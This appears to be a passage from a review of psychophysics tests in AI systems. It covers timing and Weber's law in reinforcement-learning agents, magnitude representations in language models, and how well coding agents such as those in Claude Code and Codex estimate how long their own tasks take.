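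The Weber ratio rose with spread in both people and agents, so both were less precise when the anchors were further apart. Pednekar and colleagues conclude from the agents' higher correlations that precision fell more steeply in the agents, but a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not its slope. The human points come from 18 studies with different methods, which would weaken the correlation even if the slope were the same.

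Weber's law predicts that the Weber ratio should not depend on the length of the anchors if the spread stays the same. The CTRNN agents violated this law at a spread of 3, where their ratio rose with duration (r = 0.64). The results for the LSTM agents at that spread were inconclusive.

Comparing Weber ratios between studies requires care because researchers calculate them differently. *Time Changes with the Embodiment of Another's Body Posture* uses half the distance between t₂₅ and t₇₅ and reports human ratios of about 0.3, which would be about 0.6 on the Chronocooked scale. *Beware bisection* defines the ratio as the slope of the curve divided by the bisection point.

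### Is the arithmetic mean the right human benchmark?

The contrast between people and agents may come partly from how experimenters test people. According to *Temporal bisection is influenced by ensemble statistics of the stimulus set*, the same 148 experiments leave open whether people bisect near the arithmetic or the geometric mean. One reason is that the choice of test durations affects people's bisection point. Evenly spaced durations move it toward the arithmetic mean, perhaps because people try to answer "short" and "long" about equally often.

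*A bias-free test of human temporal bisection* (Sanderson, 2024) avoided this problem by testing each person only once. Participants learned to distinguish 0.4 seconds from 1.6 seconds over 20 trials, then judged a single new duration. Three quarters of those who saw the arithmetic mean, 1.0 second, called it long. Those who saw the geometric mean, 0.8 seconds, were split about evenly. An even larger share called the arithmetic mean long when the two learned durations were 0.2 and 3.2 seconds. These results fit a bisection point near the geometric mean, where researchers usually find it in animals.

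The agents' test resembles Sanderson's more than it resembles a standard human session. Pednekar and colleagues used evenly spaced durations, but an agent that has stopped learning and starts each episode fresh cannot adjust to the mix of durations in the test. The agents may therefore be closer to people than the comparison with Kopec and Brody's data suggests. To check this, researchers would need to use several pairs of anchors and compare the agents with people who each judge only one duration.

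Even a perfect match at the geometric mean would not reveal how an agent represents time. Psychologists have associated that midpoint with a logarithmic sense of time, but Sanderson notes that a linear sense of time would give the same result if people compared durations by their ratio. An agent might also get there another way. Suppose a unit's activity rises quickly at first and then levels off, following

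h(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10).

With anchors of 2 and 32 steps, the unit's activity is 0.18 at the short anchor and 0.96 at the long one. It reaches the midpoint of those two values, 0.57, after 8.4 steps. That is close to the anchors' geometric mean of 8 and far from their arithmetic mean of 17, so the unit would seem to follow the geometric mean, although its activity is not logarithmic and nothing calculates a ratio.

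### More timers and more ovens

The extended tasks test how well agents cope with additional timing demands. In the multi-timer task, the oven's appearance indicates which of up to five target times applies, and collecting the soup too early or too late reduces the reward. When any moment within a window counted as correct, 83% of CTRNN runs reached the required performance with five timers, compared with 42% of LSTM runs. When the agent had to hit the exact step, no CTRNN run got past one timer, while 63% of LSTM runs did. In the multi-oven task, agents had to sort soups from several ovens that started at different times. They succeeded at 79% of the bisections with two ovens but only about a quarter with three. With three ovens, 56% of runs reached the required performance when all the ovens started together, compared with none when the starts were staggered. Another extension adds more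 delivery counters, and CTRNN agents did better than LSTM agents on it. These tasks show differences in what the networks can learn, but no standard human experiment corresponds to them, so they cannot yet show whether an agent's limits are human-like.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

A statistical test may find no significant difference because any difference is too small to matter, or because the data are too few or too scattered to reveal it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls confusing the two one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. An agent passes the constant-CV test when its CV shows no significant trend, so it could pass only because the data are inadequate. Wearden and Lejeune raised the same problem for human data, and Pednekar and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures can show that an agent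 departs from a human law but not that it follows one.

The fixed-interval results show that the constant-CV test can be misleading. The CTRNN with 125 units passed because its six CV values showed no significant trend, even though they varied erratically from 0.22 to 1.12. The LSTM with 256 units failed because its CV declined steadily, even though it varied only from 0.09 to 0.17.

Equivalence tests address this problem. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains that researchers first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a positive difference that large and one to rule out a negative difference that large. With the usual 5% threshold, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

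The limits need a justification. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale on which patients start to feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. For timing, a limit of 10% of the target would be reasonable, since people were off by about that much from the 500-millisecond target in Wearden and Wehrman's experiment.

Applying this limit to two of the Chronocooked results reverses both verdicts:

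| | LSTM, 8 units, target 12 | LSTM, 125 units, target 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average first oven check | 12.50 | 22.75 |
| Number of checks | 18 | 48 |
| Ordinary test | No significant difference (p = 0.447) | Significant difference (p = 0.003) |
| 90% confidence interval | 11.4 to 13.6 | 22.1 to 23.4 |
| Limits of 10% around the target | 10.8 to 13.2 | 21.6 to 26.4 |
| Equivalence test | Not shown to match | Matches within 10% |

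The small LSTM passed the ordinary test because its results were too uncertain to reveal a difference, while the larger one failed because its results were precise enough to reveal one of about 5%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the checks come from at most four trained networks. A proper equivalence test would count each network as one subject and need many more networks.

The same method could test Weber's law. Researchers would decide what change in the Weber ratio between short and long anchors is too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out any larger change. The lack of a significant correlation at a spread of 2 does not rule out a larger change.

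### Steps, seconds and missing human data

Time in Chronocooked advances in whole steps, which makes short durations difficult to compare with human ones. For a target of 4 steps, the smallest possible error is 25% of the target. A CV of 0.15 would require a standard deviation of 0.6 steps. To reach that, an agent that was never more than one step off, and was early as often as late, would have to miss the target on 36% of trials. For a target of 24 steps, one step is about 4% of the target, so an agent's scatter can vary much more finely.

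Bisection has a similar problem, because only one duration, 7 steps, lies between anchors of 6 and 8. If an agent classifies both anchors correctly, the position and slope of its curve depend almost entirely on how often it chooses "long" at 7 steps.

Steps also make counting easier. People tend to count when they time anything longer than about 1.2 seconds, and Wearden and Lejeune explain that counting makes the CV fall as durations get longer. The falling CV of the LSTM with 256 units could therefore mean that it was counting steps with occasional errors. Researchers could test this by varying how much time each step represents. An agent that only counted steps would then misjudge the time, and to do better it would need information about how long each step lasted.

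People have not yet done the Chronocooked tasks, although Pednekar and colleagues plan online versions for them. The human patterns come from people who judged or produced durations in laboratory tasks, not while playing a cooking game. If the game advanced only when the player pressed a key, people could keep time by counting key presses, so it would have to run in real time, with short durations or a distracting task such as reading aloud digits that appear at irregular moments. The researchers could then compare repeated trials by one person with repeated trials by one trained agent, using the same starting position and definition of a response.

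## Psychophysics with language models: answers and internal representations

Researchers have also looked for the laws of human psychophysics in language models. Most of these experiments test how the model handles magnitudes described in its input, such as numbers, distances and durations, rather than whether it can act at the right moment.

### Answers and hidden states

An experimenter can simply ask a model questions. In a forced-choice task, the model picks one of two options, such as the larger of "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In an estimation task, it replies with a number. Before answering, the model computes a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities are a finer measure than the answer alone, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference lead to the same answer but differ in how clear the difference was to the model. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in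 Large Language Models* (2026) used these probabilities when a model compared the contrast of two image patches or the sizes of two circles.

The layout of a question can determine the result. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) planned a forced-choice test, but the models scored 50% because their answers depended on the order of the options. The test worked only after Cacioli labelled the options A and B and used the chat format the models had been trained on.

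Experimenters can also measure the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Hidden states are lists of numbers that each layer of a transformer computes for each piece of the text. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point and measure the distances between points. If the point for 8 is close to the point for 9 and far from the point for 2, the hidden states contain information about the sizes of the numbers.

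### How models space out numbers

Cacioli used both approaches on two models from 2024 trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The study measured how magnitudes are spaced in the hidden states, gave the models forced choices, measured how precisely the hidden states separate neighbouring magnitudes, and changed the hidden states directly.

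To measure spacing, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 7 is a quantity". For each number, the five hidden states at a given layer were averaged to give one point. Cacioli then compared the distances between all 325 pairs of points with the distances that different theories predict:

linear: d = |a − b|

logarithmic: d = |ln a − ln b|

The gap between 100 and 1,000 is a hundred times the gap between 1 and 10 on a linear scale, but the two gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale because both are tenfold increases.

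This method, called representational similarity analysis, ranks the pairs from closest to furthest apart, once by the model's distances and once by the theory's, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. The 325 pairs are not independent because they involve only 26 numbers, so Cacioli shuffled the numbers 10,000 times to find out how much agreement would arise by chance.

The main test covered the 16 layers in the second half of each network, and the logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one at every layer. At the layers where it fitted Llama best, its correlation with the model's distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. Cacioli found that the logarithmic scale also fitted better for 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 physical distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For durations, a power function fitted better than a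 logarithm at some layers, including 9 of Llama's 16.

The result is stronger evidence against linear spacing than for a logarithmic scale, because any scale that compresses large numbers smoothly would rank the pairs in a similar order. The way numbers are written also matters. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested six models from 2024, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the distances jump where numbers gain a digit, at 10 and 100. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a fixed jump to the logarithmic scale raised its best correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 around 100, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 around 10. Cacioli found no comparable jump at 15 or 150, or between temperatures that people would call cold and hot.

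Larger models encode number size too. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found units that responded strongly to number size in all 17 models they tested, which were released in 2024 and 2025 and had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they selected units by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only units whose activity rose or fell steadily. A selection method that allowed for curves also found units that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. A researcher who used only the straight-line method could easily conclude that units favoring mid-range numbers did not exist.

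### How well models compare magnitudes

For the forced-choice test, Cacioli wrote 1,500 pairs of quantities in different formats, with the larger between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller. Llama chose correctly 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities, as Weber's law predicts. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites for people. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so the true value could be well outside that range.

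Llama's accuracy also changes with the ratio differently from a typical person's. A person who is right 75% of the time at a ratio of 1.2, and whose accuracy follows a logistic function of the logarithm of the ratio, would be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama was right 75% of the time at 1.05 and only 89% at 3, so a Weber fraction in the human range is weak evidence that it compares quantities as people do. Many of its mistakes probably came from working out what the expressions meant, since it compared plain digits with 99.9% accuracy.

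Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy tracked the absolute difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. It also scored only 50% when comparing plain digits. Cacioli attributes this to a failure to use its knowledge of number size. But in the part of the study that altered hidden states, both models compared plain digits with more than 97% accuracy, so Mistral's failure probably depended on how the question was presented.

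Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another 2024 model. It had logarithmic spacing at all 14 layers in the main test and a Weber fraction of 0.18, with an even wider confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.53. Logarithmic spacing is not enough to produce good answers. The version of Llama without instruction training had spacing at least as logarithmic as the instruction-trained version's, but it scored 50% on the comparisons because it could not follow the instructions.

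Llama and Mistral also performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their hidden states spaced these magnitudes logarithmically. The problem may have been that the questions mixed units, as in comparing 1 year with 200 days. The hidden states grouped expressions by unit more than by size. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not. The models may therefore have been able to compare durations but not convert between units.

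Compression also appears in the answers of newer models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. The fitted curves raised the amount to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so doubling the money changed the predicted feeling by less than a third.

### Do models use this spacing?

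As with the timing agents, information inside a language model may have no effect on what it does. Activation patching tests this by changing the hidden states partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

Cacioli first fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of a number from the model's hidden state for that number. The formula defines a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space along which numbers appear to get larger. Cacioli then moved the hidden states along that direction while the model compared quantities and, as a control, along ten random directions.

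At layer 5 of Llama, moving along the number direction changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. Cacioli concludes that the early layers are involved in the comparison but the later ones hardly are, despite their orderly spacing.

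The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, where the early layer had 2.9 times the random effect and the later one 2.3 times. The test was also exploratory. The planned version used plain digits, on which the models were already so accurate that their answers had little room to change. With 4,096 coordinates and only 26 numbers, many formulas would have fitted perfectly, so the chosen direction may not be the one the model uses. The later layers could also use number size in a way that a shift along one straight line does not affect, or the model could have finished the comparison by then.

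In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) found a similar result for something closer to timing. They tested ten models, each with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, on documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. A linear decoder applied to the hidden states could identify how many sentences had passed since the last language switch with 84% to 96% accuracy (chance was 33%). It could also identify how many had passed since the last topic change, though less accurately.

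Zhang and Marin-Llobet then shifted the hidden states to change the count that the decoder read, and succeeded 94% of the time. But changing the language count from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on whether the models predicted English or German next. At full strength, this change had a larger effect than an equal shift in the topic count in only five of the ten models. The models' predictions did depend on the schedule of switches, so the models must have used some information about it, but perhaps not in the form that the decoder read.

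### Efficient coding

Efficient coding is a theory of why brains might compress magnitudes. A system with limited capacity should represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Suppose a value s occurs with frequency p(s), and f(s) is its position on an internal scale. In a simple version of the theory, the scale is most stretched out where values are most common:

f′(s) ∝ p(s).

If the frequency of a value s falls in proportion to 1/s, then the internal scale f(s) is logarithmic. A fixed step on that scale then corresponds to a fixed percentage change in the value, which gives Weber's law.

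Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a public collection of web pages and found that their frequency falls roughly as n^−0.77. The models' logarithmic spacing therefore fits the general idea, even though transformers do not face neurons' limits on energy use and firing rate. Cacioli suggests that the statistics of the training text may be enough to produce this spacing.

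The predicted and measured exponents match less well. With a frequency of n^−0.77, the formula above gives a scale of n^0.23, on which the gap between 100 and 1,000 is about 2.9 times the gap between 1 and 10. The best-fitting exponent in the hidden states was about 0.01, which makes the two gaps nearly equal. Cacioli treats both scales as approximately logarithmic, but the models compress large numbers more than this simple formula predicts.

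Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the models with different number frequencies. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar training experiment on a different pattern. Language models represent numbers partly through waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They trained models with 300 million parameters on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies the same. The waves still appeared, but a simple classifier could no longer tell a number's last digit from the model's representation of it. Frequencies alone can therefore produce a pattern that looks like knowledge of numbers but lacks the structure that would make it useful. A similar experiment could test whether frequencies also produce logarithmic spacing.

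### Scatter and the scalar property

Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, used the same hidden states to look for the scalar property (a constant CV). For each number, Cacioli measured how far the five sentences' hidden states were from their average, then fitted

scatter ∝ n^α.

Cacioli took an α of 1 to mean that the scalar property held, but α was negative at all 16 layers in the main test in all three models (Mistral and the two versions of Llama). Scatter fell as numbers grew, which Cacioli describes as the reverse of the scalar property. Along the direction in which the numbers varied most, α averaged about −0.2 in the two instruction-trained models and −0.09 in the untuned Llama.

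That conclusion depends on the scale. If numbers are spaced logarithmically, equal distances in the hidden states represent equal percentages. A scatter of 0.1 on a natural-log scale corresponds to about 1 at the number 10 and about 100 at the number 1,000, so scatter that stays the same in the hidden states already gives a constant CV. In general, if position is proportional to ln n, then

CV ∝ n^α,

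and the scalar property requires an α of 0, not 1. With an α of −0.2, the CV falls by a little over a third for every tenfold increase, and the scatter measured in numbers still grows. After Cacioli corrected for the average effect of each sentence, α was between −0.005 and −0.009, which is close to a constant CV on this reading. The results are therefore much less clearly opposed to the human pattern than the title suggests.

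More basically, scatter across five sentences is only a proxy for noise. When psychologists measure scatter in people, they repeat the same trial and get different responses. A transformer given the same sentence twice produces essentially the same hidden states, so the scatter across sentences reflects how much the context changes the representation of a number. It is as if a psychologist had asked someone once about seven apples and once about seven miles. Five sentences are also too few to measure the scatter for each number precisely.

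Context may also explain why scatter falls as numbers get larger. Scatter had a correlation of about 0.84 with how often a number appears in text. Cacioli suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts, so their hidden states change more from one sentence to the next. Since common numbers are mostly small, the correlation cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

### Estimates and the Bayesian observer

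Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, introduced BayesBench to test whether language models' estimates show the same pull toward the average as people's. It has four estimation tasks:

- where a marker lies on a line, from 0 to 1
- the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one
- the straight-line distance between the start and end of a winding path
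- the length of a conversation, from its transcript

The first three tasks come as text, an image or both. Each task has three sessions with overlapping ranges, as in the ready-set-go experiment on people, and the prompt includes earlier trials with the model's own answers.

The researchers fitted several models of behaviour to the answers. In the simplest Bayesian one, the static Bayesian observer, the average estimate for a true value x is

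μ = (1 − w)x + wm, with w = τₚ / (τₚ + τₓ),

where m is the value the observer expects in advance, τₚ is the precision of that expectation and τₓ is the precision of the observation. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance.) If the true ratio of two lines is 0.8, the expected value is 0.5 and w is 0.2, the average estimate is 0.74.

A good fit would not show that a language model weighs its uncertainty. The formula is a straight line in x, so any tendency to answer closer to the middle would fit equally well. A model could show this tendency just by giving answers similar to those already in its prompt.

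Ma and colleagues therefore also tested how w changes when the conditions change. A Bayesian observer should rely more on its expectations when an image is blurred or after it has seen more trials. Their Bayesian Consistency Score uses five manipulations: constant blur, increasing blur, a longer history, a warning that the observations are noisy, and a numerical range for recent values. For each manipulation, a model gains a point if w rises or stays the same and loses a point if w falls. It gets zero if w exceeds 0.9, because its answers then barely depend on what it was shown. With five manipulations in each of three tasks, the total ranges from −15 to 15.

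The nine models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and eight models from 2025. The scores are not whole numbers because they are averages over repeated resamplings of the data.

| Model | Parameters | Line ratio | Marker location | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | Undisclosed | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active at a time | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
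| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | Not listed | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | 32 billion | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 24 billion | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Undisclosed | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

More accurate models generally scored higher, but the results varied a lot between tasks. Qwen2.5 VL got the maximum score for marker location and a negative score for line ratio, which is hard to reconcile with a general Bayesian strategy. Some points may also reflect following instructions, because the warning about noise explicitly told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. The blurred images included no such instruction and are closer to how psychologists test people.

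BayesBench also tests whether models combine text and images well. If the errors in the two are independent, the best weight for the text is

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image),

where σ² is the variance of the answers based on that source alone. People often weight sight and touch in roughly this way.

GPT-5 Mini was poor at combining the text and the image, although it was one of the most accurate models and had the highest consistency score. In the path task, its error with only the text was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. With only the image, it was about 20%. If these errors reflect the reliability of each source, the image should get only about 0.25% of the weight, yet it noticeably influenced the model's answers when both were available. The researchers could not completely turn off GPT-5 Mini's step-by-step reasoning, so it may have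 calculated the distance from the text instead of estimating it. Llama-4 Maverick combined the two sources better than the formula's weighted average.

### Distances between years

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of calendar years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which produced a million ratings per model. Ten models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, both released in 2024, and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose sizes are undisclosed.

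The researchers expected the models to treat the present as a reference point, with years becoming harder to tell apart the further they are from it. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, they defined the distance as

d = |ln|2025 − i| − ln|2025 − j||.

This makes 2005 and 2015 about 14 times as far apart as 1815 and 1825. For years on opposite sides of 2025, they added the logarithms, which oddly makes 2015 twice as far from 2035 as from 1925.

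In six of the 12 models, this measure explained the ratings better than both the ordinary logarithmic distance between the years as numbers and the number of digits that must change to turn one year into the other. Some of the margins were small. For the largest Qwen model, this measure explained 31% of the variation, the logarithmic distance 28% and the number of changed digits 30%.

As a control, Li and colleagues asked the models to rate the similarity of the same figures, but called them numbers instead of years. The ordinary logarithmic distance then fitted best in nine models. This supports the idea that the word "year" changed the judgement, but GPT-4o is an exception. The distance from 2025 explained 65% of the variation in its ratings of numbers and 54% in its ratings of years. GPT-4o may have read numbers such as 1874 as years even without the label.

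In a separate analysis that did not assume a reference year, five models each distinguished neighbouring years best at a fairly clear point between 2010 and 2024. This could reflect the amount of writing about each period. Models built to represent the meaning of text also placed years far from the present close together, and distance from 2025 explained 52% to 64% of the variation in the distances between years. Li and colleagues think part of the pattern came from the training text. They had no human ratings for comparison, so the study shows a kind of compression known from people, but not that people would judge these years the same way.

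The evidence for an internal "present" also depends on the test. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), six models shifted from favouring the past tense to favouring the present tense as the year named in a sentence got later. But when the question implied the year through an event, the four models tested kept favouring the past tense, even for future events.

### Knowing about time and keeping time

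Judging years, guessing the length of a transcript and timing an interval require different abilities:

| Task | What the subject receives | One way to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how similar 1815 and 1825 are | Two dates | Know some history or compare the digits |
| Estimate how long a conversation lasted | A transcript | Count the words and divide by a typical speaking speed |
| Produce a 10-second interval | A signal to start | Use something that changes as time passes |

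Human-like compression of calendar years is no reason to expect human-like scatter in timing. Assuming a rate of 150 words a minute, a model can work out that a 1,500-word transcript came from a conversation of about 10 minutes. It can do so without having experienced those 10 minutes, and it would receive the same text if the speakers had paused for an hour halfway through. The sentence counts that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found also track position in a text, not time. A rat can learn to press a lever after 30 seconds without knowing anything about years or speech. Estimating how long its own work will take is a different task again for an agent.

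Tests of language models that use sound are closer to human timing experiments because the input has a duration. In *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026) tested 21 models that accept audio, from older ones such as Qwen2 Audio 7B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. The models had to recognise familiar tunes played at different speeds. People typically recognise these tunes when each note lasts between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. With longer notes, people still hear each note clearly but no longer hear a tune.

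No model could reliably name the tunes without help, so the researchers included labelled recordings in the prompt. Seven models then did well enough for the main test, and most of them performed best at speeds within the human range. But the labelled recordings used notes of 320 milliseconds, which is also in that range. When the researchers changed the speed of those recordings, the models' best speed moved with it, so for most of the models the apparent match with people came largely from the examples. Accuracy generally fell at slow speeds, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised about 80% of the tunes when each note lasted several seconds.

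## Language-model agents judging how long their own work takes

Abbood and colleagues played recorded tunes to models, so the input included each tune's duration. When a language-model agent spends ten minutes writing and running code, however, its input may contain no sign of how long that took.

### What elapsed time is for an agent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The order of the tokens shows the sequence of events, but not how much time passed between them. The reinforcement-learning agent that Pednekar and colleagues trained on videos received a frame at every time step, even if the frame was blank. A language model that calls a tool, however, stops computing until the result arrives. Unless the surrounding software adds a timestamp, the model receives the same text whether the tool took a second or an hour.

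Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish this standby state from the active state, in which the model is generating text. In the active state, the number of tokens could serve as a rough clock:

T = n × s,

where n is the number of tokens and s is the number of seconds each one takes. At 0.02 seconds per token, 1,500 tokens take 30 seconds. The model could in principle keep track of n, but it has no direct access to s. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code that take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The code could be identical in all three cases.

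The time an agent takes still affects how well it does. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, with a fast decision model called Jev on six types of game. When the games paused while the models computed, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, its average score was 1.51, compared with 13.51 for Jev.

Some human timing tasks make little sense under these conditions. In reproduction and temporal bisection, the subject may have to judge a silent interval, which leaves no trace in a text model's input. Timestamps turn these tasks into subtraction problems. Interval production is possible without a clock if the model writes while it waits, but the amount of text is then almost its only evidence of how much time has passed. Pednekar and colleagues note that psychologists design timing tasks to prevent counting. Verbal estimation fits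 best, because the agent can judge the duration from a transcript of its work. A forecast made before the work starts is not a timing task in this sense, because no time has passed yet.

### Longer text as longer time

Wang and colleagues gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and at least 93% of the time when the prompt also included the token counts.

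The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. Accuracy fell to 48% and 27% in the two smallest models, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, still scored 99%. With both misleading timestamps and token counts, even the two models with about 70 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning scored below 50%, while QwQ-32B again scored 99%.

The results from Wang and colleagues support the claim that language models associate longer text with longer writing times, which is narrower than their conclusion that models have some awareness of time passing. The models were comparing finished conversations, which a person could also do from two printouts without having seen either conversation take place. BayesBench similarly had models estimate a conversation's length from its transcript.

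Their other experiments are also open to simpler explanations. Most models shortened their answers, by up to 21%, when a user claimed to be in a hurry, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may just associate "quick" with "brief". In a game called BombRush, the model had to find a bomb before it exploded, and each token the model wrote used up simulated time. Some models wrote less as the deadline approached, but the game displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so they did not have to track time themselves.

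### Estimates before and after a task

Garikaparthi asked each model to forecast how many seconds it would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a poem or fixing a bug, and then had it do the task.

| Model | Median forecast divided by actual time | Correlation between forecast and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 (not significant) |
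| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The small open models typically forecast too little time, so the main finding, that forecasts were 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to the two GPT models. The wording of the question may also have contributed to their overestimates. It offered "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers, and copying the first for a 5-second task gives a forecast six times too long.

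Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 counter-intuitive pairs, the task labelled harder was faster. For example, a hard programming task took 9.4 seconds and a medium logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs (18%). Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so GPT-5 probably judged by apparent difficulty.

This evidence is weak, though. The times differed by less than 5% in three of the pairs, and in one of those the listed average time is longer for the harder task. The other three models scored 45% to 55%, which is close to chance.

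The models' estimates after finishing a task were no better than their forecasts. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In six longer tasks that required tools, five of GPT-5's forecasts were 6 to 10 times too long and the other was 26 times too long. Its estimates after finishing these tasks ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual duration.

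GPT-4o made different errors on these tasks. Four of its six runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that they reached a time limit. Its forecasts for these four runs were off by a factor of 2.5 at most, but its estimates afterwards were only 1% to 5% of the true time, in some cases 30 seconds.

A more informative test varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at the highest. This ratio would have stayed the same if its forecasts had grown in proportion to its working time. The extra reasoning made the work take longer, which brought the actual time closer to the overlong forecasts.

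### Claude Code and Codex

GPT-4o and GPT-5 date from 2024 and 2025. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks, from science questions to research projects that could take days. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, software that lets a model run commands and edit files and returns the results to it.

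All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes. Their median working times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. On average, Fable's forecasts were 1.3 times as long as the work took, Astra's 1.4 times and Sol's about 3 times. People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy.

Earlier work in the same project found that the error depended heavily on task length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for almost any programming task. Opus seemed accurate because it happened to take 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an early report on the project, reported average over-predictions of 3 times for Fable 5 and 7 times for Sol. The error was largest on short tasks and disappeared only for tasks of several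 hours. Forecasts that vary too little from task to task can produce this pattern.

To measure how much forecasts vary with the task, the researchers fitted

ln(forecast) = a + b ln(working time).

If b is 0, the agent gives the same forecast for every task, and if b is 1, its forecasts are proportional to the time it needs. In the early programming experiment, b was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. In the full study, it was 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Newer models may be better at forecasting, but the full study's 222 tasks were also much more varied, which makes it easier to tell long ones from short ones.

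*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, but its forecasts were much the same in both harnesses. Forecasts based on how Sol was actually going to work should have reflected this difference.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken, while removing information in stages. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, and fairly accurate when they had only their transcripts, which contained clues such as file dates and messages like "Finished in 2.34s". When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Short science questions caused much of Sol's and Astra's error. Without those questions, the typical errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

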